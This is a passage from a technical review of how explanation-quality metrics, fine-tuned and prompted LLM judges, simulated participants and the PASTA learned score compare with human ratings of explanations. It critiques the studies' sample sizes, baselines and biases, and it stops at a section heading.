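Small samples are an even bigger problem for the combined models. A linear model with all seven metrics must estimate eight numbers from 20 to 24 explanations. Under standard assumptions, if the metrics were pure noise, such a model fitted to 24 explanations would have a squared error nearly 50% higher than that of predicting the mean. A model whose metrics had some predictive value could still do worse than predicting the mean. The negative R² values and the decline in performance beyond three or four metrics are therefore weak evidence for the "structural mismatch" that Liedeker and colleagues' paper describes.

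The R² of 0.33 is probably an overestimate. It is the best result from 127 combinations, tested on 25 explanations, and random forests for the same rating averaged only 0.07. The paper presents this case as representative, but it is more favourable than most, since random forests averaged −0.47 across the whole study.

The explanations were also quite similar, because one method produced them all. That method aims for small changes and realistic results, so there were probably few bad counterfactuals for a metric to detect. The combined ratings averaged 2.10, with a standard deviation between explanations of only 0.22, and some of that spread must be noise. If individual ratings of the same explanation had a standard deviation of 0.7, the average of 24 ratings would have a standard error of 0.14. About 40% of the variance between explanations would then be noise, which would shrink every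 correlation by about a quarter.

One remedy is to include worse explanations on purpose. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals, some of which researchers had altered to widen the range of quality. But a wider range doesn't guarantee that metrics will agree with human ratings. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues varied the correctness of explanations from 100% to 55% in a study of 200 people, and not every difference changed how well people understood the AI.

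Two of Liedeker and colleagues' findings hold despite these limits. First, with 85 explanations, an observed correlation below 0.1 means the true correlation is unlikely to be much above 0.3, or about 0.4 after allowing for noise in the ratings. So six of the seven metrics could not replace human raters across these three datasets. Second, the reversal for diversity is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true correlation were the same in both datasets, a gap as large as the one between even the weakest correlations reported, −0.38 and 0.37, would occur less than 1% of the time. That figure somewhat understates the role of chance, because diversity stood out among many comparisons. Still, a metric that tracks ratings on one dataset needs to be tested again on any new one.

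### An earlier test on question answering

Researchers doubted automated scores before this study. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) tested systems from the public leaderboard of HotpotQA. In this benchmark, a system receives a question and parts of ten Wikipedia articles, and must answer the question and explain its answer by selecting the sentences that support it. The leaderboard ranks systems by joint-F1, which measures how much the answer and selected sentences overlap with those that human annotators marked.

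Seventy-five crowdworkers rated 15 systems, with five people assigned to each. Ten of the systems were real entries and five were artificial, such as one that paired the annotators' answers with random sentences. Each person worked through 25 questions and rated whether each explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct, and whether it helped them understand how the system had reached it. At the end they rated the system's usability and the mental effort it required.

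Most correlations between the automated scores and the human measures were below 0.5, which Schuff and colleagues describe as weak. But they used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means that the scores agree on 75% of pairs, which is still useful. However, the artificial systems probably raised some correlations, because both people and metrics can easily distinguish random answers from real ones.

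The annotators' own answers and sentences have a perfect joint-F1 by definition, but seven real systems received higher usability ratings. The gap was small, with the annotators' answers and sentences rated 0.83 and the second-placed system 0.90, and five raters per system are too few to support a strong conclusion.

Schuff and colleagues also cite two studies of free-text explanations. The best automated score had an average Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.29 in the first study and 0.39 in the second. In the second study, people's ratings of clarity and informativeness correlated with each other at 0.82. Noise in the human ratings alone is therefore unlikely to explain the automated scores' much lower correlation, unless the same errors affected both sets of ratings.

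Joint-F1 also seemed to track human ratings less closely over time. Among systems submitted within a 12-month window, its correlations with human ratings fell from moderate to low as the window moved later, and some became negative. Schuff and colleagues explain this by Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. They may be right, but there were only ten real systems over about three years, so each window contained only a handful. Later systems may also have been more alike, which would lower the correlations even if nobody had optimized for the score.

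### A leaderboard without averages

Schuff and colleagues propose a leaderboard that ranks systems on several scores without averaging them. A system shares first place if no other system is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Removing those systems and repeating the comparison gives second place, and so on.

Suppose system A scores 5 and 2 on two measures, system B scores 3 and 4, and system C scores 2 and 3. A and B share first place because each beats the other on one measure. C ranks second because B beats it on both. This ranking doesn't require anyone to decide how much usability is worth a given amount of mental effort.

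However, the ranking produces many ties. In a ranking of 15 systems on six human measures, eight tied for first place. One was 63rd on the official leaderboard, and another was an artificial system that gave random answers with the correct supporting sentences. A system can share first place by being best on a single measure, so this kind of leaderboard also needs a minimum standard for essentials such as correct answers.

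### Feature weights in fraud detection

A larger study found a similar gap for feature weights. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input features. The versions differ mainly in what they substitute for a feature when calculating the output without it.

The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. Every version used the same screen layout, so only the weights and the text derived from them differed. Participants marked explanations as clear or confusing and rated their confidence in their own decisions as weak, moderate or strong. The researchers tested whether the metrics for each explanation predicted those answers, accounting for differences between participants, datasets and cases.

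Standard metrics predicted both clarity and confidence poorly. These included deletion and insertion scores, as well as sparsity, which researchers often assume makes an explanation easier to understand. The large number of reviews makes this result less subject to chance than Liedeker and colleagues' figures for single datasets. But eight versions of one explainer may look similar to an analyst, and a choice between "clear" and "confusing" is a coarse measure. Metrics might better distinguish explainers that differ more.

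### Closer agreement

A metric can agree better with human judgments when it accounts for the person who receives the explanation. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) began with a pilot in which 20 crowdworkers imagined that a bank had rejected their loan application. In each of 20 scenarios, they chose between two counterfactuals that would get the loan approved. They preferred the one with better proximity (closer to the original application) about 63% of the time and the sparser one (fewer features changed) about 69% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

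The researchers chose pairs on which proximity disagreed with a version of it weighted by their own estimates of how hard each feature is to change. So the 63% is also the rate at which people disagreed with the weighted version, and the figure could be quite different for pairs not selected this way.

In a second study, 41 people each made 25 choices, and the researchers fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices to learn that person's weight for each feature. Weighted proximity multiplies each change by its feature's weight and adds up the results. Suppose the loan applicant from the earlier example could either earn 7,000 more or borrow 5,000 less. The changes are 0.07 and 0.10 as shares of each feature's range, so the higher income is better by ordinary proximity. If the applicant finds income twice as hard to change as the loan, the weighted figures are 0.14 and 0.10,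 so the smaller loan is better by weighted proximity.

The same people returned for a second session and chose between a counterfactual that scored well on ordinary proximity and one that scored better on their own weights. They chose the second kind 80.2% of the time. Ordinary proximity matched only about 20% of their choices, down from 63% in the pilot, largely because it was being tested against better weights.

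Choudhury and colleagues also found that people have limits on the changes they would accept. One participant ruled out any credit score above 780 because getting there would take years of on-time payments. The researchers' model first discards counterfactuals beyond a person's limits, then picks the one with the lowest weighted proximity. It predicted 27 of 32 choices, or 84.4%. They caution that this figure may be too high because they derived the model from the same study. The figure also covers only cases in which both options were within the person's limits, so it doesn't test the model's first step. With 32 choices, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 93%.

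This metric is no longer fully automated, because it needs 25 choices from each person before it can score anything for them. It also predicts which change people would rather make, which is a narrower question than whether they find an explanation satisfying.

*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) reports closer agreement for a metric that needs no human input. The study applied seven metrics to eight explainers for brain scans and compared the results with radiologists' assessments and two kinds of anatomical evidence. Many widely used metrics had negligible correlations with the clinical evidence. Only robustness, the stability of explanations when researchers retrain the network from a different random starting point, aligned strongly with the radiologists' assessments and both kinds of anatomical evidence.

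An explainer can be robust without being faithful. If it marked the same part of the brain for every network, it would be perfectly robust, and radiologists would probably approve if they expected that part to matter, but its maps would contain no information about any particular network. A useful additional test would be to train one network with a planted shortcut, like the snow in the wolf photographs, and another without it. A faithful explainer should produce different maps for the two.

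## Language models trained to rate counterfactual explanations

The metrics that Liedeker and colleagues tested do not account for how hard it is to change jobs or lower one's blood sugar. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, learn a good deal about this from their training text, so they might predict ratings that formulas cannot. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) tested this idea by collecting ratings of 30 counterfactuals and training LLMs to reproduce the ratings.

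### The ratings

Each counterfactual asks the participant to imagine being the person it describes. In one, the participant is 31, has had one pregnancy and has an increased risk of diabetes. Their medical readings include a glucose level of 173 and an insulin level of 160. According to the explanation, they would avoid the increased risk if their glucose fell to 130 and their insulin rose to 181. A note beside the explanation gives the normal range for insulin as 16 to 166, so the change would raise their insulin from a normal level to an abnormally high one.

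The 206 participants rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on overall satisfaction, feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust, understandability and fairness. Trust here meant only the belief that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome. Participants rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal.

Domnich and colleagues took explanations from counterfactual algorithms and altered some so that the set included both good and bad ones. Some explanations changed a person's age, and others moved hours of study and average grade in opposite directions. As a result, average satisfaction ranged from 1.4 to 5.2 across explanations, with a standard deviation of 1.11, compared with 0.22 on Liedeker and colleagues' four-point scale. The researchers excluded ten people for careless answers, identified by signs such as rating a change of birthplace as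 feasible. Each average comes from the remaining 196 people, so it contains little noise.

A counterfactual that someone has edited may no longer be true of the model, and participants had no way to tell whether it was. Their ratings measure whether the advice sounds sensible, which is a form of plausibility.

### What predicts satisfaction

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* uses the same data to predict each person's satisfaction with an explanation from their other seven ratings of it. The fitted equation, with rounded weights, is:

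satisfaction = 0.18 + 0.36 × feasibility + 0.36 × trust + 0.17 × completeness + 0.08 × complexity + 0.07 × consistency + 0.02 × fairness − 0.07 × understandability

An explanation that scores one point higher on both feasibility and trust should therefore score 0.72 points higher on satisfaction. The equation accounts for 76% of the variation in satisfaction, and a linear model accounted for about 72% when tested on explanations not used to fit it.

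Without feasibility and trust, the figure drops to 58%. The paper concludes that the other five qualities matter too, but the 58% includes everything they share with feasibility and trust. The weight of completeness rises from 0.17 to 0.41 and that of consistency from 0.07 to 0.32, which suggests that these two qualities partly reflect the effect of the missing ones. Comparing the full equation with one that uses only feasibility and trust would better test what the other five add.

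All these percentages probably overstate how far the qualities determine satisfaction, because the same person rated both. If one rater gave every explanation a 5 on every question and another gave every explanation a 2, feasibility would predict satisfaction perfectly, although neither rater had distinguished one explanation from another. The paper did find groups of generally high and generally low raters. Participants also answered the eight questions in a fixed order, with satisfaction first, so that answer may have influenced the others.

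Trust has a further advantage over the other predictors because the questionnaire's definition of it was close to its definition of a satisfying explanation, one that "effectively explains how to reach a different outcome". Predicting the satisfaction of half the participants from the other half's ratings of feasibility and trust would reduce the problem of shared raters, but it would leave only 30 data points, one for each explanation.

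Complexity appeared largely unrelated to the other qualities. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together, placed feasibility, trust, consistency, fairness and completeness in one group, with loadings between 0.63 and 0.79, while complexity had a loading of 0.03. According to the paper, this suggests that extra detail need not make an explanation less satisfying.

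However, the ideal is in the middle of this scale, and these methods measure straight-line relationships. If explanations at −2, 0 and 2 had satisfaction ratings of 2, 5 and 2, the correlation would be zero even though complexity determined satisfaction completely. The paper's charts show something like this pattern, with high satisfaction clustering near 0 and low satisfaction more common at the extremes. Distance from 0 would have been a better predictor. The data also included few overly complex explanations, since average complexity ranged from −1.03 to 0.84.

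### Fine-tuning the models

To train LLMs on these ratings, Domnich and colleagues averaged them across participants and sorted the averages into "low", "medium" and "high". The 30 explanations, each rated on eight qualities, gave 240 examples. Each example gives the LLM a definition of the quality and the text of the explanation, and the LLM must answer with one of the three words. Fine-tuning adjusts the LLM to make the correct word more probable. The researchers left the original model unchanged and trained a small set of additional parameters, which takes much less memory than training the whole model.

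The researchers held out a fifth of the examples for testing in two ways. The metric split holds out six examples for each quality, but other ratings of the same explanations remain in the training data. An LLM could therefore learn that people found an explanation infeasible and use that to predict how satisfying they found it. The question split avoids this by holding out six explanations together with all their ratings.

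| Model | Metric split, before | Metric split, after | Question split, before | Question split, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 80% | 45% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 85% | 50% | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 85% | 59% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 63% | not trained | 58% | not trained |

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the Llama models from 2024, so the scores before training are weak evidence of what current LLMs can do. Training produced large gains for every model. After training, Llama 3 70B never confused "low" with "high" in either test. On unseen explanations, its accuracy for satisfaction rose from 50% to 88%, but its accuracy for trust stayed at 50%.

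The researchers also trained Llama 3 70B on the answers of four participants chosen from different clusters. Accuracy rose to between 87% and 90% for three participants but only to 66% for the fourth. These tests used the metric split, so the training data included each person's other ratings of the same explanations.

### Six questions and a missing baseline

The 81% for Llama 3 70B is about 39 correct answers out of 48. If the 48 were independent, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 68% to 90%. The real uncertainty is larger because they are not independent: they concern only six explanations, and people's ratings of different qualities tend to move together. Each quality has only six test cases, and even a perfect score on six independent cases is compatible with a true accuracy of 54%.

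Domnich and colleagues picked the six test questions by hand from questions they had designed to provoke a good or bad rating on a particular quality, and these may be easier to rate than an explainer's typical output. They also chose training settings through "extensive testing" but describe no separate data for this. If they compared settings on the test questions, the reported accuracy is too high. Accuracy also varied between trials, and in an earlier one with the same prompt and no training, Llama 3 70B scored 72% on preliminary ratings from 100 participants.

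Domnich and colleagues compare their results with the 33% expected from random guessing. They do not report a stricter baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer. For individual satisfaction ratings, that score would be 45%, since 2,666 of the 5,880 ratings were low. But the LLMs predicted average ratings, and averaging moves ratings towards the middle, so the 45% figure may not apply to their task.

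The published means and standard deviations suggest that roughly 62% of the 240 examples are "medium", if the averages follow a bell curve and the boundaries between classes are at 2.5 and 4.5. An LLM that always answered "medium" would then have matched or beaten Llama 3 70B before training, and Llama's 81% after training would be about 19 points above that baseline. The paper describes its classes as balanced, which would put the baseline nearer 33%, but it gives neither the counts nor the boundaries. No explanation averaged below 3.92 on understandability, so it seems that none could have been "low" on that quality. The ratings are public, so counting the classes in the six test questions would give the actual baseline.

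The results are good evidence that LLMs can learn something about these ratings from fewer than 200 examples, but weak evidence that a trained LLM could rank new explainers. Domnich and colleagues call the dataset's size a considerable limitation and warn that explainers optimized for the LLM's ratings could score well without giving better explanations.

### LLM judges without special training

Most researchers skip the training and ask a general-purpose LLM for a rating, a practice known as using an LLM judge. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, compared 38 people with GPT-4o (2024) and Mistral 7B (2023) as judges. The judges decided which of two species an iris flower belonged to, given a LIME explanation, similar flowers from the training data, or no explanation. They then rated how understandable, satisfying,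 complete, useful and trustworthy the explanation was.

People and LLMs both distinguished having an explanation from having none. People's ratings of LIME and of the similar flowers did not differ significantly on any of the five statements, whereas GPT-4o's did on all five. This doesn't show that GPT-4o is more perceptive, because its ratings varied so little between runs that even trivial differences would have been statistically significant. Wang and colleagues ran it 38 times to match the 38 people, but those runs are closer to one participant answering repeatedly.

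In the flower task, explanations changed how accurately people classified the flowers but did not significantly change GPT-4o's accuracy. GPT-4o probably had little need of an explanation, because the prompt included the flower's measurements and the averages for each species. It was therefore not rating the explanations' usefulness from experience of using them. Wang and colleagues conclude that LLMs are not yet ready to replace human judges.

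### Agreement in newer studies

Later studies report closer agreement, at least on rankings. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had one LLM rate the output of five explainers on eight qualities while playing a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. Its ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with human ratings. One of the eight qualities is faithfulness, but the prompt describes only the task, the prediction and the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people without access to a model's reasoning can rate only the plausibility of an explanation, and the same applies to an LLM judge.

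In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) compared how 14 LLMs and 216 people rated explanations of film recommendations. The rank correlation between the LLMs' ratings and people's was moderate, but agreement on the actual ratings was low and depended on the LLM's size and the quality being rated. Most of the LLMs date from 2025, and the commercial ones were small, cheap versions, so the strongest current models might do better.

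In the same study, an LLM wrote the explanations from 18 different prompts, 11 of which contained no information about how the recommender had chosen the film. Any reasons those explanations gave for the recommender's choice were therefore guesses. Wardatzky and colleagues found that neither people nor LLMs reliably detected non-factual content, so even an LLM judge that agreed perfectly with the human raters would not have detected it reliably.

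How closely LLM judges match people also depends on which quality they rate, and the pattern varies between studies. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), which covers explanations of image classifications, LLM judges matched people closely on conciseness, with an agreement score of 0.92. But in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), which covers explanations of software failures, they matched people well on causes and remedies and less well on brevity. The second study had only 24 explanations and 12 participants, and the participants disagreed with one another about brevity.

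Disagreement among people limits how well any judge can match their ratings. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.48 between judges and people on whether a plan for testing an explanation was sound. The human raters also agreed with each other less on this question than on others, and the researchers dropped the question from their official scores.

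### Known biases

Wardatzky and colleagues cite research showing that LLM judges favour text from their own model family and options that come later in a list. The first bias could affect their study, because the LLM that wrote the explanations was also one of the 14 judges. Shuffling the options and choosing a judge from another model family are simple precautions.

Averaging ratings from several LLMs helps only if their errors differ. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) used three LLM judges to rate trustworthiness. Ratings from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B had a correlation of 0.86, while those from Gemma3-27B had almost no correlation with either. No judge's ratings correlated significantly with the results of a user study. The highest correlation was 0.50 with a p-value of 0.10, which implies only about 12 data points, so the true correlation could be anywhere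 from slightly negative to above 0.8. This range is too wide to determine whether the two judges that agreed were right.

The same three LLMs did better in Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, which uses three of Domnich and colleagues' questions. Three people and the three LLMs rated counterfactuals that three methods produced for ten news articles. Both groups preferred the same method on every question, and the agreement between them was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The LLMs gave more extreme scores than people, but their average feasibility scores differed less between methods. On feasibility, the best method led the worst by 2.0 points among people and by 0.6 among LLMs, and the LLMs ranked the other two methods in the opposite order from people.

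LLMs may be worse at rating explanations in specialist subjects. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), LLMs judged whether extracts from human rights cases were enough to explain a predicted outcome. Their agreement with a legal expert was fair at best, and their judgments were less consistent than the expert's. The result is uncertain because the study used only 30 documents and one expert.

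### Simulated participants

LLMs can also take the place of people in studies that measure performance instead of opinion. *ConSim* (2025) gives explanations to GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5, both from 2024, and measures how well these LLMs predict the explained model's outputs. It cites earlier work in which such simulations tended to lead to the same conclusions as human studies, and presents simulation as a way to help decide which human studies are worth running.

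However, a simulated participant may respond to explanations differently from people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, tried to predict another LLM's answers before and after seeing explanations. In one condition, the share of all questions it predicted correctly rose from 45% to 59%. Most of this improvement came from attempting more questions (76% instead of 61%), since its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 73% to 77%. Explanations may not increase the number of questions people attempt by as much.

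Telling an LLM to play a particular kind of person is also unreliable. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes an earlier study in which different LLMs gave significantly different responses to the same instructions, and only one reproduced the expected finding that the wording of a choice affects economists less than lay people. This is a reason to be cautious about the simulated manager and end user in *XAI-Arena*, since one LLM played every role.

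*UnexpectedParrots* proposes a more modest use for simulated participants: testing a questionnaire before people answer it. Researchers read the LLM's reasoning to see whether it interpreted each question as they intended, then correct the wording and collect the actual ratings from people.

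## PASTA, a learned score for explanations of image classifiers

Domnich and colleagues trained their models on ratings of 30 explanations, too few to show whether a learned score works for new explainers. For *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues collected ratings of about 21,100 explanations of image classifiers. These rated explanations make up the PASTA dataset. They also trained a small network to predict the ratings, and its prediction is the PASTA score.

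### The explanations and the annotators

The dataset starts with 1,000 photographs, 250 from each of four collections. The collections cover indoor scenes; everyday objects and animals; cats, dogs and cars; and monuments in four architectural styles. Seven classifiers labelled the photographs, and 20 explainers explained the labels.

Fourteen of the explainers produce saliency maps. The other six produce concept explanations, which list things a person might name in a picture, such as a wheel, a beak or a pointed arch. Most of these six explain concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first estimate which concepts are in the picture and then predict the class from those estimates. An explanation of the prediction "car" might give a large weight to "wheel" and a smaller one to "headlight".

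The researchers paired explainers with classifiers in 46 combinations and used about 21 of these for each photograph. For each of the 21,100 resulting explanations, five annotators answered six questions, which produced 633,000 ratings.

Only 24 people gave these ratings, so each would have rated about 4,400 explanations. An appendix to the paper gives a figure of 147 explanations per person, which would total only about 21,000 ratings, so one of the figures must be wrong or count something else.

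The 24 annotators were 19 to 37 years old and all based in India. The researchers designed the procedure with a psychologist, taught the annotators about deep learning and explainers, and met them every week to clear up confusion. The training and meetings probably prevented many misunderstandings, but they may also have taught everyone the same idea of a good explanation, and more ratings from the same people would not reveal that. The dataset records the annotators' views in detail, but they are a small sample of the people who might use explanations.

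### The six questions

Annotators answered each question on a five-point scale.

| Topic | Question, paraphrased | Intended quality |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Does the explanation agree with how I would explain the predicted class? | Trustworthiness |
| Trust | Can I trust the explanation overall? | Trustworthiness |
| Clarity | Is it easy to understand? | Complexity |
| Universality | Could many people understand it, whatever their age, gender, country or culture? | Objectivity |
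| Small change | How much does the explanation change after a slight change to the image, when the prediction is good? | Robustness |
| Large change | How much does it change after a strong change to the image, when the prediction is bad? | Robustness |

A low answer is good for small changes and a high answer is good for large ones, because the explanation should stay the same if the prediction does and change if the prediction changes.

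Kazmierczak and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that highlights a dog as the reason for predicting "cat", which is clear but implausible. The ratings show such a gap, averaging 3.46 for clarity but only 2.83 for match.

None of the questions measures faithfulness, because the annotators had no way to know what the classifiers relied on. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, which treats PASTA as the closest competitor to its own method, nevertheless lists faithfulness among the qualities the annotators rated. The match question measures plausibility almost by definition. For each combination of explainer and classifier, the published average ratings for trust and match differ by at most 0.02 points, so annotators seem to have trusted an explanation to the extent that it matched their own.

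### What the annotators preferred

FullGrad with ResNet50 had the highest average rating of any combination on the match question, at 3.50. FullGrad is an explainer that combines information from all the layers of a network, and ResNet50 is a widely used image classifier. With another classifier, the transformer ViT-B, FullGrad averaged only 2.28. This 1.22-point gap is not much smaller than the 1.50 points between the best and worst of all the combinations. A rating therefore describes an explainer applied to a particular classifier, and a study with one classifier may not show which explainer people would prefer for another. ResNet50 generally did better than the other classifiers, perhaps because, as Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest, it played a large part in the development of many explainers.

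They also report that annotators preferred saliency maps to concept explanations on every question except the one about large changes. The published averages suggest that the preference is slight. If each combination counts equally, both formats average about 2.8 for match, and saliency maps average 3.5 for clarity, compared with 3.4 for concept explanations. The two formats were also used mostly to explain different classifiers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the format from that of the classifier.

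The researchers also compared the ratings of saliency maps with automated metrics. They measured faithfulness by altering the parts of the image each map marked as important or unimportant and recording how the classifier's confidence changed. Across four ways of altering the image, the correlations with match and trust ratings ranged from −0.05 to 0.11. The study used thousands of maps, so it is unlikely to have missed a strong relationship by chance. But the metric may be weak. In one version, every explainer tested on ViT-B or on CLIP, another of the classifiers, had an average faithfulness of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a metric that barely separates the explainers would not correlate strongly with anything.

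Sparser maps received slightly lower ratings for clarity (correlation −0.08) and match (−0.14). As in the fraud study, there was no sign that sparsity helps.

### How the network predicts a rating

PASTA first turns the explanation into a picture or text. It overlays a saliency map on the photograph as a coloured heatmap, much as the annotators saw it, and converts a concept explanation into a text list of the 15 most important concepts in order.

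A vision-language model then converts the picture or text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers train such models on images and captions so that a picture and a matching description receive similar embeddings. This lets a single scoring network handle both formats. The vision-language model's parameters stay fixed ("frozen") while the scoring network learns from the ratings.

Finally, the program adds the predicted class to the embedding, and the scoring network converts the result into a predicted rating. The network's training target is the mode of the five annotators' votes, which Kazmierczak and colleagues chose because annotators often disagreed strongly. When they trained on the mean instead, the rank correlation for the match question rose from 0.50 to 0.53, probably because the mean is less noisy.

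Training minimizes a weighted sum of three kinds of error. Suppose two explanations have modes of 4 and 2, and the network predicts 3 and 3.5.

- The similarity loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predictions and the modes. It is 0 whenever the predictions are proportional to the modes, so predictions of 2 and 1 would be perfect by this measure. Here it is 0.08.
- The squared-error loss measures the distance from the actual ratings. Here it is (1² + 1.5²)/2, or about 1.6.
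- The ranking loss applies when the network puts a pair in the wrong order. It multiplies the difference between the two predictions by the difference between the two modes, which gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 here. For a pair in the right order it is 0.

The weights are 1 for similarity, 0.001 for squared error and 0.01 for ranking, so the total is about 0.09, most of it from the similarity loss.

The scoring network receives the explanation and the predicted class but no other information about the classifier. Suppose two classifiers both label a photograph "wolf", one because of the snow and the other because of the animal. An explanation that highlights the animal would get the same PASTA score for both, although it is faithful only to the second.

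Even removing the predicted class lowers the rank correlation for the match question only from 0.501 to 0.497, although that question is about how well the explanation fits the class. The class may be redundant for most photographs, since a correct label is usually obvious from the picture. Testing the network only on mislabelled photographs would show whether its scores distinguish a good explanation of "wolf" from a good explanation of "husky".

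### Keeping images and explainers apart

Each photograph appears in the dataset with about 21 explanations. If these were split between the training and test data, the network could score well on the test by learning which photographs' explanations tend to get high ratings. Explainers pose the same problem because their maps often have a recognizable style. The network could learn that maps in FullGrad's style get high ratings without learning anything that would help it rate a new explainer.

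Kazmierczak and colleagues therefore separate both the photographs and the 46 combinations. They randomly choose 70% of each and train only on explanations whose photograph and combination were both chosen, which is about 49% of the dataset (0.7 × 0.7). They take the validation and test data from the 9% for which neither was chosen, and discard the rest. They repeat the procedure five times with different random choices.

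This test is demanding, but the explainers in it are not necessarily new. The procedure treats each combination as a separate explainer, so GradCAM on ResNet50 could be in the training data and GradCAM on CLIP in the test data. Several of the other explainers are variants of GradCAM. The test photographs also come from the same four collections as the training photographs. The results are therefore better evidence of how PASTA scores new variants of familiar explainers than of how it would score an unfamiliar explainer applied to, say, medical scans.

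### Accuracy

The researchers tried four vision-language models. These results are for SigLIP, which did about as well as any of them. The human column shows how closely a randomly chosen annotator's votes followed the modes.

| Question | Rank correlation, PASTA score | Rank correlation, one annotator | Mean squared error, PASTA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Trust | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
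| Clarity | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Universality | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Small change | 0.21 | 0.85 | 1.40 |
| Large change | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

If the scores and ratings follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.50 means that the PASTA score puts two explanations in the right order about 67% of the time. A correlation of 0.25 means it does so about 58% of the time, not much better than chance. The weighted kappa results are similar, at 0.47 for the PASTA score and 0.85 for one annotator on the match question.

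The human figures are too high because each annotator's own vote helps to determine the mode. If five annotators chose grades from 1 to 5 at random, each would match the mode about 46% of the time, while a sixth person choosing at random would match it only 20% of the time. Comparing each annotator with the mode of the other four would be fairer.

Noise in the modes also lowers the PASTA score's correlations, so the real gap between the score and an annotator is smaller than it appears in the table. The published figures don't show how much smaller.

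The squared errors are harder to interpret, because the lowest is for the question about large changes, where the rank correlation is also lowest. Nearly every explanation changed a lot after a strong change to the image, and the averages for the 46 combinations all lie between 3.8 and 4.8. A program that always predicted 4.5 would have a low squared error on this question without distinguishing between explanations.

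Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute the weaker results to subjective questions, less varied ratings and the uncertainty that the altered images add. The results for the last two questions may have a simpler cause. As the paper describes it, the scoring network receives only the original explanation, while the annotators compared it with the explanation of the altered image. The network would then have to predict how much an explanation changed without receiving the second version.

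A more powerful scoring network might not help much. A support vector machine, a simpler method, reached the same rank correlation of 0.50 on the match question, which suggests that the embeddings and ratings are the main limits.

Even if a score is unreliable for single explanations, averaging it over many images could make it useful for comparing explainers, unless it consistently overrates one explainer's style. A direct test would be to leave several whole families of explainers out of training and check whether the PASTA score ranks them in the same order as the annotators do.

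### Choosing an explainer for each image

Kazmierczak and colleagues demonstrate three uses of the PASTA score, all with the version trained on match ratings. The first is to choose an explainer for each image. They apply 13 explainers to ResNet50's prediction and keep the explanation with the highest PASTA score. FullGrad's explanation scores highest for nearly half of the images, which is consistent with the high average rating annotators gave it.

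Kazmierczak and colleagues then check the chosen explanations with a metric called faithfulness correlation. In its usual form, the metric hides random sets of pixels and measures how well the drop in the classifier's confidence correlates with the importance the map gives those pixels. The chosen explanations averaged 0.0627, compared with 0.0579 across all the explainers. They conclude that PASTA can make explanations easier to interpret "without compromising their faithfulness".

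Average faithfulness did not fall, but this is not much of an achievement because both averages are close to zero, and a perfect score would be 1. The paper gives no margin of error for the difference of 0.0048 between them.

The benefit to people is also unproven, because nobody rated the chosen explanations. Picking the highest of 13 imperfect predictions favours explanations whose predicted scores are too high, so the average PASTA score of the chosen explanations will tend to be higher than the ratings people would give them. It would be more informative to have new annotators compare these explanations with those from FullGrad. If the annotators had no preference, there would be little reason to run 13 explainers.

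### Comparing model sizes

The second use is to test whether larger classifiers are harder to explain. The researchers applied five explainers to four sizes of CLIP. The PASTA score fell with size for GradCAM, XGradCAM and EigenCAM, which build their maps from activations, the values of a network's internal units for a given image. In one example it fell from 3.12 for the smallest version to 2.75 for the largest. The score did not fall this way for LIME and SHAP, which alter the image and observe how the prediction changes.

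Kazmierczak and colleagues think the most likely cause is that large vision transformers store information in a few image patches, often in the background, which gives those patches unusually high activations. Maps built from activations would then show bright spots that look meaningless to a person. This is plausible and would explain why LIME and SHAP were unaffected. If so, the problem lies in how some explainers read large models, and larger models are not necessarily harder to explain.

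However, this evidence is indirect, because no annotators rated the maps for the four sizes and the decline is only a prediction about human opinion. The steepest drop was between the two smallest versions, which differ in patch size as well as number of parameters. If the classifier does use information in those background patches, marking them could be correct.

### Steering RISE

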